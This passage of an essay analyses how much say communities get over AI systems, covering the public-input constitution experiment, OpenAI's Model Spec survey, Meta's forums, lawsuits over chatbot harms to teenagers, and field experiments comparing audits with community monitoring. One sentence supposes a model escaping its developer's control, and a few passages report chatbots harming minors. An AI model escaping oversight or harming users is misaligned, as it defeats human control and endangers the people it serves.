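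Many AI projects give affected communities a little say, but few give them much. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 AI projects with some documented way for outsiders to influence decisions, and classified only three as "co-governance".

| Degree of say | What the community can do | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Find out that a system exists and what it does | Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers of the algorithms they use, with a channel for feedback |
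| Consulted | Give an opinion that officials are free to reject | Detroit residents spoke against police facial recognition in September 2020; the city council voted for it anyway |
| Guaranteed a review | Make a recommendation that officials must consider before they decide | Oakland's council must consider the advice of a privacy commission before it approves surveillance technology |
| Joint decision | Negotiate terms that neither side can change alone | No known case at a frontier developer |
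| Veto | Stop the project | Ohio towns voted to ban data centres; no known case for a frontier model |

Arnstein illustrates what a joint decision requires with a case from Philadelphia, where a residents' organisation won five of the eleven seats on a planning committee, and officials could not send a plan to the city council until they had settled their differences with the residents. The nearest AI equivalent may be UbuntuAI, a proposal for African artists to jointly build a collection of their work and license it to developers for payment. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues described it as still exploratory in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024).

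Voters in some Ohio towns have blocked data centres locally, but a developer can still build in the next town and train the same model there. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, and all but one went in favour of restrictions. Trapnell reports that Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua approved outright bans, while four other Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, Illinois, opposed data centres, but that referendum was only advisory. In some Indigenous language projects, the community has a different kind of veto. It controls the licence to its language data, so it can refuse to let a developer use that data in a model.

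Researchers disagree about how much power participants usually get, partly because they count different things. *Power and Public Participation in AI* (Corbett, Denton and Erete, 2023) applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research and found that most of it informed or consulted people. Mushkani counted 39 community-led projects and only six public consultations, but had excluded projects in which outsiders had no documented influence. Even among the projects included, people helped define the problem in 85 but took part in training in only 16 and in model development in only nine. *Going public* (2023), which drew on interviews in commercial AI labs, found a piecemeal approach that gave participants no power to make decisions.

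A higher rung on Arnstein's ladder isn't always better. She lists objections to community control, including higher costs, fragmented services and local opportunists who treat poor residents no better than their predecessors did. She took these objections seriously, but she also took seriously the complaint that every other approach had failed.

### Knowledge that experts lack

One argument for giving communities a say is that it makes reviews more accurate:

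1. Some of an AI system's harms depend on how particular people live, speak or work.
2. Those people notice some of these harms when developers and auditors do not.
3. A review that misses the harms will reach worse conclusions.
4. Therefore reviewers should ask the people affected.

Arnstein describes a case in Denver where planners saw that local shops overcharged poor residents and concluded that the residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that these shops also gave credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Similarly, a patient may know that a clinic's note-taking software makes mistakes transcribing the local dialect, which an auditor testing it on standard English would miss.

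The usual objection is that ordinary people lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI system. Arnstein saw the same problem in Providence, Rhode Island, where black representatives asked why the city planned four playgrounds for the white district and two for theirs. An official answered with a long technical explanation of land costs. Most residents evidently did not understand it, but they endorsed the plan.

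Residents can deal with this by hiring experts who answer to them. The Philadelphia organisation received more than $20,000 a month from the city's programme, enough to employ its own planners and organisers. People can also often report a harm accurately without being able to explain it, as a driver can report that the brakes have failed.

Some disputes that look technical are also about values. An outside ethical review of the Allegheny software concentrated on how accurately it predicted maltreatment. In separate research, affected families complained that the county was treating poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Parents do not need statistics to argue that the county should not use poverty this way, even if poverty predicts maltreatment well.

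But local experience gives communities no advantage over specialists on some questions, such as whether a model could help to build a biological weapon.

### Consent and voice

Another argument would apply even if the experts had missed nothing:

1. Nobody should hold power over people's lives unless those people consent or have a real way to object.
2. An employer or public body that uses AI to make decisions about people holds such power.
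3. Those people often cannot opt out. A family cannot ask the county not to score it.
4. Therefore they need a way to give or refuse consent, or at least a voice.

Requiring every person's consent would let one refusal block a system that everyone else wanted, so the argument better supports giving people a say than requiring their consent. They can have that say after the decision is made. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that citizens should be able to challenge decisions through courts and ombudsmen. A rejected applicant could then contest the result without having helped design the software.

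Elected representatives may not give a community enough of a say if other voters easily outnumber it. Arnstein quotes Adam Walinsky making this point about Bedford-Stuyvesant, a poor district of New York with 450,000 residents. Its needs had always got lost in a city of eight million, and it took a lawsuit to win the district its first member of Congress in 1968. A small group harmed by an AI system could be outvoted just as easily.

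The people who speak for a community may not resemble it. A 1968 government study found that the residents involved in one large programme came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class, so their agreement was a poor guide to what the unemployed or the young wanted. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the review, because an unrepresentative volunteer can still find a real fault but can't consent for anyone else. Organisers could draw participants by lot from the people affected, or let the community elect them.

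Communities also disagree among themselves. At the Detroit hearing, the activist Tawana Petty objected that the city was using a racially biased technology against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate replied that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena criticise the council for treating Petty's objection to the surveillance itself as one preference to weigh against others. That describes the council's approach fairly, but crime victims are affected too, and someone had to decide between the competing demands.

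A fair procedure matters more when communities disagree. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "participation ledger", a record of people's input and the influence it had. Such a record could show whose values a developer used and how it combined them. The losing side could then see why it lost, although the ledger can't determine who should win.

### A hearing for those who bear the costs

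A more modest argument starts from fairness:

1. People who gain from an AI system often impose costs on others who gain little.
2. Anyone who imposes a serious cost on others owes them a chance to object beforehand and a reasoned answer.
3. Therefore those who gain should hear the people who will pay.

Affected communities include data labellers, artists and people who live near a data centre, whether or not they know anything that the experts don't. Giving them a right to be heard would require less of a developer than giving them a right to decide, because the developer could listen to the artists, answer them and still refuse what they ask for.

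Being consulted also takes time and energy from the participants. Some residents in Arnstein's account went to three to five meetings a week. One woman complained of the constant surveys that "the surveyor gets $3 an hour, and my washing doesn't get done that day." After years of campaigning in Detroit, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted".

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) recommends paid community steering bodies for high-risk systems, with authority over what evaluators test first and what a system must achieve before anyone deploys it. But people paid by a developer can become dependent on it, as auditors do on their clients. Arnstein reports that some mayors privately boasted of hiring militant black leaders to silence them. Paying community members from a fund that the developer does not control would reduce that danger, much as a central fund did for the pollution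 auditors in Gujarat.

### Too many groups to consult

All three arguments are easier to apply to one county's software than to a general-purpose model, which Suresh and colleagues call a foundation model because other companies build products on top of it. Such a model may affect millions of people in unrelated situations, and each group has to compete for a single developer's attention.

Suresh and colleagues argue that communities face a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much they can shape an AI model itself. One reason is that developers have little incentive to share control. The other is that people contribute most when discussing a situation they know. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in the classroom, but much less about whether a model should value respect above clarity. The researchers reviewed several participation methods, including Anthropic's poll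 on its model's rules and OpenAI's grants for public-input projects, and found that participants had little say over whether or how anyone would use the model.

They propose moving most participation closer to where people encounter the technology, by adding two layers above the foundation model. In the "subfloor", organisations from one field, such as medicine or journalism, would set standards and build tools that they share. In the "surface" layer, the people affected by a particular use would decide whether they want it and on what terms.

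Patient groups from different communities could pool recordings of their dialects to improve a shared speech model for the clinic's note-taking software. They could also use the recordings to design audits for the errors they fear most. A hospital's patients and staff could then use the audit results to decide whether to allow the software in the examination room. No hospital would have to do all the testing itself, and patients could still refuse the software.

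People in a field can also put pressure on the developer together. One newspaper can do little to stop a developer from training on its articles, but a media union could negotiate a licence and payment for many publishers and writers at once. These cases are hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues discussed each with a specialist. They admit that the layers could make it harder to say who is responsible for a harm, and that powerful companies could gain control of a subfloor organisation too.

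The proposal answers the objection well for harms that arise in a particular use, but it does much less about catastrophic risk. If a model's weights are stolen or the model escapes its developer's control, a hospital's decision not to use it makes no difference. The developer makes the decisions that matter for those risks at the foundation layer, where Suresh and colleagues think communities have the least influence.

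### Participation-washing

Critics use the term "participation-washing" when an organisation presents people's involvement as a share of power that they don't have. Sloane and colleagues, who warned the machine learning field about it in 2020, include involvement that exploits people. They distinguish three forms of participation:

- *Participation as work* is labour that improves a system, often without consent or pay. Someone who identifies traffic lights to prove they are human may be labelling data for a company.
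- *Participation as consultation* is a short exercise such as a workshop. It can turn into a performance, particularly when a city requires one before it will grant a permit.
- *Participation as justice* is a long partnership from which both sides benefit. Sloane and colleagues doubt that it fits easily with a business that wants to sell one product everywhere.

Official records can make a consultation held for show look as if it influenced decisions. Pandey and Saxena argue that institutions record what they can count, such as meetings and comments, and lose the objections that would constrain them most. They chose their three cases to differ from one another, so their study can't establish how common this is. A rejected objection also doesn't prove that a consultation was a sham, since officials can listen carefully and still disagree.

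Several questions would help an outsider to tell real input from display:

- *Could the organiser still have dropped the project?* Detroit's police signed their facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input, three years before the hearing.
- *Could participants change the subject?* At the Allegheny meetings, presenters reassured people that the software used only data the county already had. The official documents do not record anyone's objection to scoring poverty.
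- *Did the organiser say what it changed, or why it refused?* Mushkani considers a project's record insufficient unless it identifies who took part, at what stage, which decisions they influenced and how.
- *Can anyone enforce the arrangement?* In 2021 Detroit began to require a public hearing and a council vote before police adopt new surveillance technology. The rule has an exception for emergencies, and the police define what counts as one.

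Oakland does best on these questions, because its commission reviews a technology before the city acquires it and the council must by law consider the commission's advice. Even there, campaigners went to court, alleging that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to hand over documents the commission had requested. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff to follow up its requests.

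## What public and community input has changed at AI companies

When AI companies ask outsiders how a model should behave, they mostly ask samples of the general public, which include few of the people a chatbot has harmed. Groups with a grievance, such as authors and bereaved parents, have more often used lawsuits, strikes and the press.

### Rules written by a thousand Americans

Anthropic used to train its Claude models with a *constitution*, a written list of principles. Claude wrote two answers to a prompt, a model picked the one that better fit a principle from the list, and training pushed Claude towards the chosen answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, tried replacing Anthropic's list with one from the public (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

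The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

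The organisers did not simply take the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants by their voting patterns into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other, and scored each statement:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included, so one that was equally popular in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each. Suppose 95% of the larger group liked a statement but only 60% of the smaller group did. About 83% of all participants would support it, but it would be excluded because its score would be 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

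*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly prevents this, since either opinion group can block a statement. But it protects only groups that the software detects, and an affected community is often a small minority within each of those groups. If a rule would hurt 5% of the people in each group and everyone else liked it, it would score 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and pass easily.

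The organisers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, and merged them into 75 principles. About half the concepts overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than bad. Two opposing statements, one favouring the common good and the other individual liberty, failed for lack of consensus. The organisers had also put forward a statement that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, but nothing like it appears in the final list.

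Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one standard. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, and the standard model scored 72.4% and 85.2%. Human raters found them about equally helpful and slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a social bias test, including disability.

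That result is encouraging, but it may partly reflect caution. The test's questions don't contain enough information for a fair answer, so a model does well by not guessing, and under several of the public's principles it should ask for clarification or avoid claims it isn't sure of. The public model also matched the opinions of every American political group two to three percentage points less well than the standard model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's rules on impartiality.

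Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody measured whether the model followed each rule. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such a model follows any specific principle in its constitution.

### One statement from proposal to product

In three similar statements about disabled people, participants proposed that AI be "adaptable, accessible and flexible", that it be accessible, and that it be understanding. The organisers combined these into principle 14 of the public constitution. Anthropic or its partner could have dropped the idea at any of seven points.

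| Step | What happened to the statements | How they could have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Someone in the sample raised the subject | The organisers set no quota for disabled people, so perhaps nobody would have |
| Moderation | The statements stayed in | Moderators could have ruled them unclear or irrelevant |
| Voting | They scored above the cut-off | The organisers chose the cut-off, and admit that no particular number was correct |
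| Merging | Three statements became one principle | Staff could have folded them into a general rule against discrimination |
| Training | The principle was one of 75 | The training prompts came from an existing set about harmful requests, few of which need have involved disability |
| Testing | Measured bias about disability fell by a comparatively large amount | Nobody tested whether disabled people found the answers more accessible |
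| Product | Anthropic added a principle on disability rights to Claude's constitution | Anthropic could have left it in the research model |

A principle can win the vote and enter the constitution but still have little influence on the model. If the software used all 75 principles equally often, principle 14 would have decided only about one training comparison in 75.

This experiment did affect a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it disclosed that it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, and credited the experiment. By the usual levels of effect, this is closest to a changed safeguard, because it altered the training of a model on sale. Participants had read in their instructions that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", but this was true only in a weak sense, because Anthropic added just one principle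 and chose it itself.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list with a long document explaining the values it wants Claude to have. Its staff wrote the document, with comments from outside experts. A separate rule chosen by public vote has no obvious place in such a document, and outsiders would find it much harder to trace its effect through training.

### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI began by paying outside teams to design ways to gather public input. It gave $100,000 to each of 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Their projects included video platforms for public discussion and tools that let a crowd audit a model.

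VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* reports that the teams struggled to reach people across digital and cultural divides and to bring polarised groups to agreement, and that public opinion could change from one day to the next. When people did agree, it could be on something bland that few developers would oppose. Rappler, a Philippine news site that had itself received a grant, reports that 85% of one team's participants supported a clause calling for AI policies to be updated regularly as new issues arose.

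Reuters' *OpenAI team to focus on democratic processes for artificial intelligence software* (2024) reported that OpenAI was forming a "Collective Alignment" team to continue the work of its grants for public input on AI. The team was the clearest result of the grants, and no known ChatGPT rule came directly from them.

### The 2025 survey on the Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that it wanted much broader public input on the document and was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports a survey of just over 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all respondents had to be able to read English.

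OpenAI showed each participant between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers and explained their rankings, but did not read the Spec or vote on its rules. OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec, and compared the two rankings.

People and the model agreed about 80% of the time. The figure is hard to interpret because it measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI concedes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected that reading. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, random ranking would produce 50% agreement. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

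OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In the first, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked them against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, but no researcher can read the responses of millions of people. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, but did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

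OpenAI adopted some proposals and put off or rejected others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the research, reproduces three of the decisions:

- OpenAI clarified its rule on political persuasion. The old text allowed "general" persuasive content. The new text allows political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party, provided it does not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.
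- Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused, because the same permission would help someone target millions of voters individually.
- A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its own intentions but needed more research and product work first.

The first change affected the wording of a document. OpenAI had good reason to refuse the second request, because participants judged one answer at a time and had little cause to think about a campaign sending out millions of answers.

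OpenAI's public sample and its expert advisers gave it opposite advice on erotica, so it could have cited either group to support what it wanted to do. OpenAI acknowledges that the public participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance, the two dangers that its well-being council later raised against "adult mode".

### Who decides what goes into the Spec

OpenAI's staff still control the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. OpenAI also says that many changes since 2024 came from public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and its efforts to gather democratic input. But the article doesn't say which change came from which source,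 so outsiders cannot tell how much the surveys contributed.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the announcement and mentions no public survey or forum behind the rewrite. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards invited the public to say where they disagreed with the balance it had struck.

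The 2025 wording on political content may well have survived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, and most of what OpenAI removed was guidance on style. But OpenAI could have changed the wording without consulting anyone who took part in the survey. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so a model may not follow a rule in it.

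### Meta's forums

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. They used Stanford's method, called deliberative polling, in which participants answer a questionnaire, read briefing material, talk in small groups, put questions to experts and then answer the same questionnaire again. The difference between the two sets of answers is an estimate of how people's views would change if they knew more about the subject.

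By the end, majorities in all four countries accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers, or behave like a human, as long as users knew. These conditional answers are more useful to a designer than a plain yes or no. But the host decides what to ask, and the briefing material can influence how people's views change.

Meta was free to ignore the forum's results, and no published chatbot policy clearly traces back to them. Meta changed its rules much faster after a journalist obtained them. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

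### Why companies rarely share decisions

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked people who work in and around commercial AI labs about public participation. The interviewees in *Going public* (2023) generally approved of it, and thought it could help to make AI more beneficial to society. They also described five obstacles:

- It costs a lot of money and staff time.
- The few people doing it are scattered around a company and often work separately.
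- Staff worry about exploiting the participants.
- Companies gain nothing by publishing what they did.
- A general-purpose model has no single setting, so it is hard to say whom to invite or what to ask them.

The later projects overcame some of these obstacles. The data from Anthropic's partnership and OpenAI's survey are public, so other researchers can reanalyse them. Online tools also made it cheaper to consult a thousand people. But neither company changed who makes the decisions, and Mushkani's 2026 catalogue suggests that outsiders still rarely take part in developing a model.

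Cost can't fully explain this. OpenAI's ten grants came to $1 million, a small sum for a frontier developer. A company that has paid for a survey could also promise in advance to adopt any rule that passed a set threshold and a safety review. A lack of incentive explains it better, because the company would give up some control over its product and gain little except goodwill.

### Bereaved parents

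Parents who blame a chatbot for a child's death have probably changed AI products more than any survey has. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself. Other families also sued. A year later the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

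Character.AI is not a frontier developer, but this is one of the few cases in which outside pressure clearly changed a release decision. The company withdrew its main product from a whole age group. The lawsuits contributed to that decision, and so did pressure from government. The US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and senators introduced a bill to ban them for minors the day before the company's announcement. But the parents had testified in Congress and given the politicians much of their evidence, so the government pressure was not really separate from the lawsuits.

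OpenAI reacted faster. On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued it over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. A week later OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT, and launched them before the end of September. It had probably been working on them already, because a company can rarely build such a feature in a month. The lawsuit more likely affected their timing and priority. The controls are a safeguard, but alerts were missing in the later test of ChatGPT for Teens, which makes it less certain that the controls reduced harm.

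### Authors, actors and data workers

Three writers sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books without permission. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on books could be lawful, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement dealt with past copying and gave authors no say over future training. Anthropic could still buy books and train on them.

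Actors got a faster result by complaining and negotiating. When OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator, on 30 September 2025, users soon made videos of real people who had not agreed to appear. Within three weeks, OpenAI had paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request. It had also issued a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, promising stronger protection for people's voices and likenesses. These complainants had lawyers, press attention and the backing of an industry OpenAI hoped to work with, so they had much more influence than an unknown person whose face appeared in a video would have had.

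After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars film studios from requiring screenwriters to use AI and obliges them to tell writers when they are given AI-generated material. This comes close to partnership on Arnstein's ladder. But no AI developer signed the contract, so it limits how studios use AI models but doesn't govern how developers build them.

Data workers have had the least success, although developers depend on their labour. In early 2023, Time magazine reported that a contractor called Sama had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter. Workers in Nairobi voted to form a union that May, and some petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate. There is no clear public example of OpenAI changing its pay or contracts in response. Because a contractor employs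 the workers, it is harder for them to bargain with or sue the developer, which sets the budget.

### Why lawsuits had more effect than consultation

Lawsuits, combined with press coverage and political attention, have changed what developers do more than consultation has. The surveys and forums produced one principle in Claude's constitution and some new wording in OpenAI's Spec. The lawsuits preceded new safeguards, a product withdrawal and a very large payment. A company can ignore a survey without penalty, but a lawsuit may lead to damages, a court order or the publication of internal documents.

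This comparison favours lawsuits somewhat, because successful ones make the news, while many others fail or end in secret settlements. Lawsuits also depend on a harm the law recognises, and on victims who know software harmed them, can identify the company responsible and can find a lawyer.

Consultation can find a problem before the damage that usually precedes a lawsuit, though the company may not act on what it hears. An OpenAI researcher reading the answers to the company's 2025 survey concluded from one conversation that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI published that finding on 27 August, the day after the Raines filed their lawsuit.

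## Field experiments that compare audits with community monitoring

METR's reviews and the companies' public surveys covered different questions at different companies, so they don't show whether auditors or communities have more effect on what a developer does. No known experiment has assigned auditors to some AI developers and affected communities to others, and there are too few frontier developers for a good one. The nearest evidence comes from studies of village roads, clinics, forests and workplaces, where researchers could compare hundreds of sites. Only the roads study tested both audits and community monitoring.

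### Missing money in Indonesian roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested audits and community monitoring in 608 villages on Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, using a grant from a national programme, typically about $8,800. An elected team of villagers bought the materials, hired the workers and had to account for the money at three public meetings. The team could steal by listing more gravel on the receipts than the supplier delivered, or by billing for wages to neighbours who had worked unpaid.

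To find out how much money went missing, Olken needed to know what each road had really cost. After construction, engineers dug ten holes at random points along the road, measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel, and multiplied by the road's length and width. Surveyors collected local prices for the materials and asked workers about their pay. Because some sand always blows off the truck, the researchers also built four short test roads from known quantities, to see how much material an honest builder loses. Olken then compared the village's accounts with the engineers' estimate:

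share missing ≈ ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated cost)

ln is the natural logarithm. If a village reported spending $8,000 and the engineers estimated $6,300, the missing share would be about 0.24, or 24%, which was also the average across the villages. The true average could be somewhat lower if the test roads understated normal losses. That error would affect all the villages in much the same way, so it matters less when comparing groups of villages.

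A village normally had about a 4% chance of a visit from the government's audit agency. Olken randomly selected subdistricts, typically of 10 to 20 villages each, in which every village would be audited. Before construction, the road teams in these 283 villages learned that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read their findings to an open village meeting. In these villages 19.2% of road spending went missing, compared with 27.7% in the others. Olken estimates that the audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or 30% of what would otherwise have disappeared, although one analysis of the roads alone gives only about five points. An audit cost $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468.

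The engineers took their measurements before the final audits. Villages already audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit, so the threat of an audit probably had more effect than any correction the auditors ordered.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but most were poor paperwork, such as incomplete receipts or unrecorded suppliers' bids. Such lapses are suspicious but rarely enough to prosecute anyone. Audits had the largest effect in villages where the head faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimates that missing spending there fell to about 6%.

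Some officials may have switched to favours that the auditors did not check, such as giving out jobs on the road. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in the others. The head may have been looking after family, or may have wanted workers who could be trusted.

### Why villagers protected wages but not gravel

Olken also tried to strengthen the villagers' own monitoring. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head usually decides who gets one. Only 30 to 50 of a village's roughly 2,500 adults normally came, and most of them belonged to the local elite. In about 400 villages, again selected at random, the researchers distributed 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In half of these villages, they attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations,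 and a researcher read out a summary of the answers at the meeting.

The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and the number of ordinary villagers at a typical meeting rose from 16 to 29. But meetings rarely led to serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back. Missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

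Although the average effect was small, the effect on wages was large. In villages that received only invitations, 18% of wages went missing, compared with 37% in villages that received neither invitations nor forms. The wage estimates are imprecise, but they all show a reduction. The share of materials that went missing hardly differed. Since unskilled wages made up only about a fifth of a road's cost, the saving had little effect on the total.

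Olken found that villagers' suspicions of corruption rose with inflated prices for materials but had almost no connection with missing wages, so villagers don't seem to have been better informed about wages. This doesn't support the possible explanation that villagers can see who gets paid but not how much gravel is in a road.

Personal gain explains the difference better. A labourer who exposed wage theft might recover the stolen pay, but one who exposed missing gravel would annoy powerful neighbours and get only a small share of the benefit of a better road, so it made sense to let someone else complain. Economists call this the *free-rider problem*. The invitations also did less to protect wages where more of the workers came from outside the village and could not attend the meetings. This fits the explanation, though Olken calls the evidence speculative.

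The comment forms worked when the village government did not control who received them. When schoolchildren took the forms home, missing spending fell by roughly five to nine percentage points, about as much as under the audits. The forms had no measurable effect when neighbourhood heads distributed them. The heads seem to have favoured people who liked the project when handing out the forms, since the comments returned were more positive even though more money was missing.

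### Two experiments in Ugandan clinics

Olken suggested that community monitoring might suit services such as medical care, because patients have a personal reason to want them to work. An experiment with 50 clinics in rural Uganda, reported in Björkman and Svensson's *Power to the People* (2009), seemed to confirm this. For some of the clinics, local organisations held meetings at which residents and staff discussed the clinic's performance and agreed on improvements. A year later, residents around these clinics were watching the staff more closely, and the staff seemed to be working harder. Deaths among children under five were about a third lower than around the other clinics.

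A larger experiment modelled on that one had much weaker results. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, followed 187 Ugandan health centres and 7,288 households. Residents near the selected centres received a report card comparing their centre with the district average. About 100 people came to a typical community meeting. Residents and staff then met to agree on what each side would do, and the organisers returned every six months to check progress.

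After 20 months, quality of care was 0.07 standard deviations higher than at the other health centres, and patient satisfaction was 0.08 higher. Both effects are small. Centres were also 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of key drugs, which was the clearest practical gain. Residents did not monitor staff more closely or use the health centres more, and the researchers found no effect on child deaths or other measures of health.

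Raffler and colleagues think the programme improved care mainly by influencing the staff directly, without pressure from patients. They suggest that this pressure never developed because residents had no realistic way to punish a nurse who neglected them and, when drugs ran out, could not tell whether the staff had stolen them or the government had failed to deliver them. Fewer than 20% of households in the villages concerned had heard of the meetings, but the researchers doubt this was the main obstacle, because those who attended should have been enough to apply pressure.

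The effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large where local government health officials came to the meetings. These officials could discipline staff, so their presence may have caused the larger effect. But they chose which meetings to attend, and they may have picked places that would have improved anyway.

Child mortality in Uganda had also fallen between the two experiments. About 117 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five at the time of the first, compared with 59 at the start of the second. In the areas of the second experiment where child mortality was highest, the programme did reduce deaths. Raffler and colleagues therefore suggest that such programmes achieve more where services are very bad to begin with. That would explain why the two results differ, but the second experiment is still the better guide to what meetings and report cards do in an ordinary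 place.

### Paid monitors for forests and water

Communities can sometimes protect a shared resource even though each person gains little by doing so. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports parallel experiments in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. The researchers introduced community monitoring of forests, groundwater or surface water in 400 randomly selected communities and compared them with 347 others. Across the six countries, monitoring modestly reduced use of the resources. It also made people more satisfied with the resources and better informed about them.

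The organisers trained local monitors and paid them to report monthly or quarterly for about a year. Payment may explain why this programme succeeded where Olken's invitations had failed to protect the gravel, since it gives monitors a reason to do the work even if everyone else benefits from it. But the researchers did not test payment separately, so the training or the regular reports may have mattered more. According to Purohit's summary of the study, monitoring achieved most where overuse was worst, which resembles the pattern in the Ugandan clinics.

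In five of the countries, at least 80% of the selected communities monitored the resource in every quarter. The exception was Brazil, where the local partners were less present over the year and the measuring equipment did not work in every community. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* adds that groundwater is especially hard to monitor and measure. So payment and training may not be enough when people cannot easily observe what they are supposed to monitor.

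### Safety inspections and injuries

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) examined physical injuries rather than missing money or overused wells. It compared 409 Californian workplaces that the safety regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that were not picked.

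Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers detected no loss of jobs, wages or sales. This is good evidence that outside inspection can reduce harm. But the study compared inspection with no inspection, so it does not establish that inspectors do better than workers would. The inspectors could also order repairs and impose fines, which no outside evaluator of an AI developer could do under the voluntary arrangements of 2026.

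### Who would notice an AI harm, and who would act

These experiments are a better guide to some AI harms than to others. The table sorts four of these harms by the conditions that mattered in the villages.

| AI harm | Can the people affected notice it? | Does anyone gain personally by acting? | Could a researcher measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant | Sometimes, if they know software was involved | Yes, they may get a job or compensation | Yes, by comparing decisions across many applicants |
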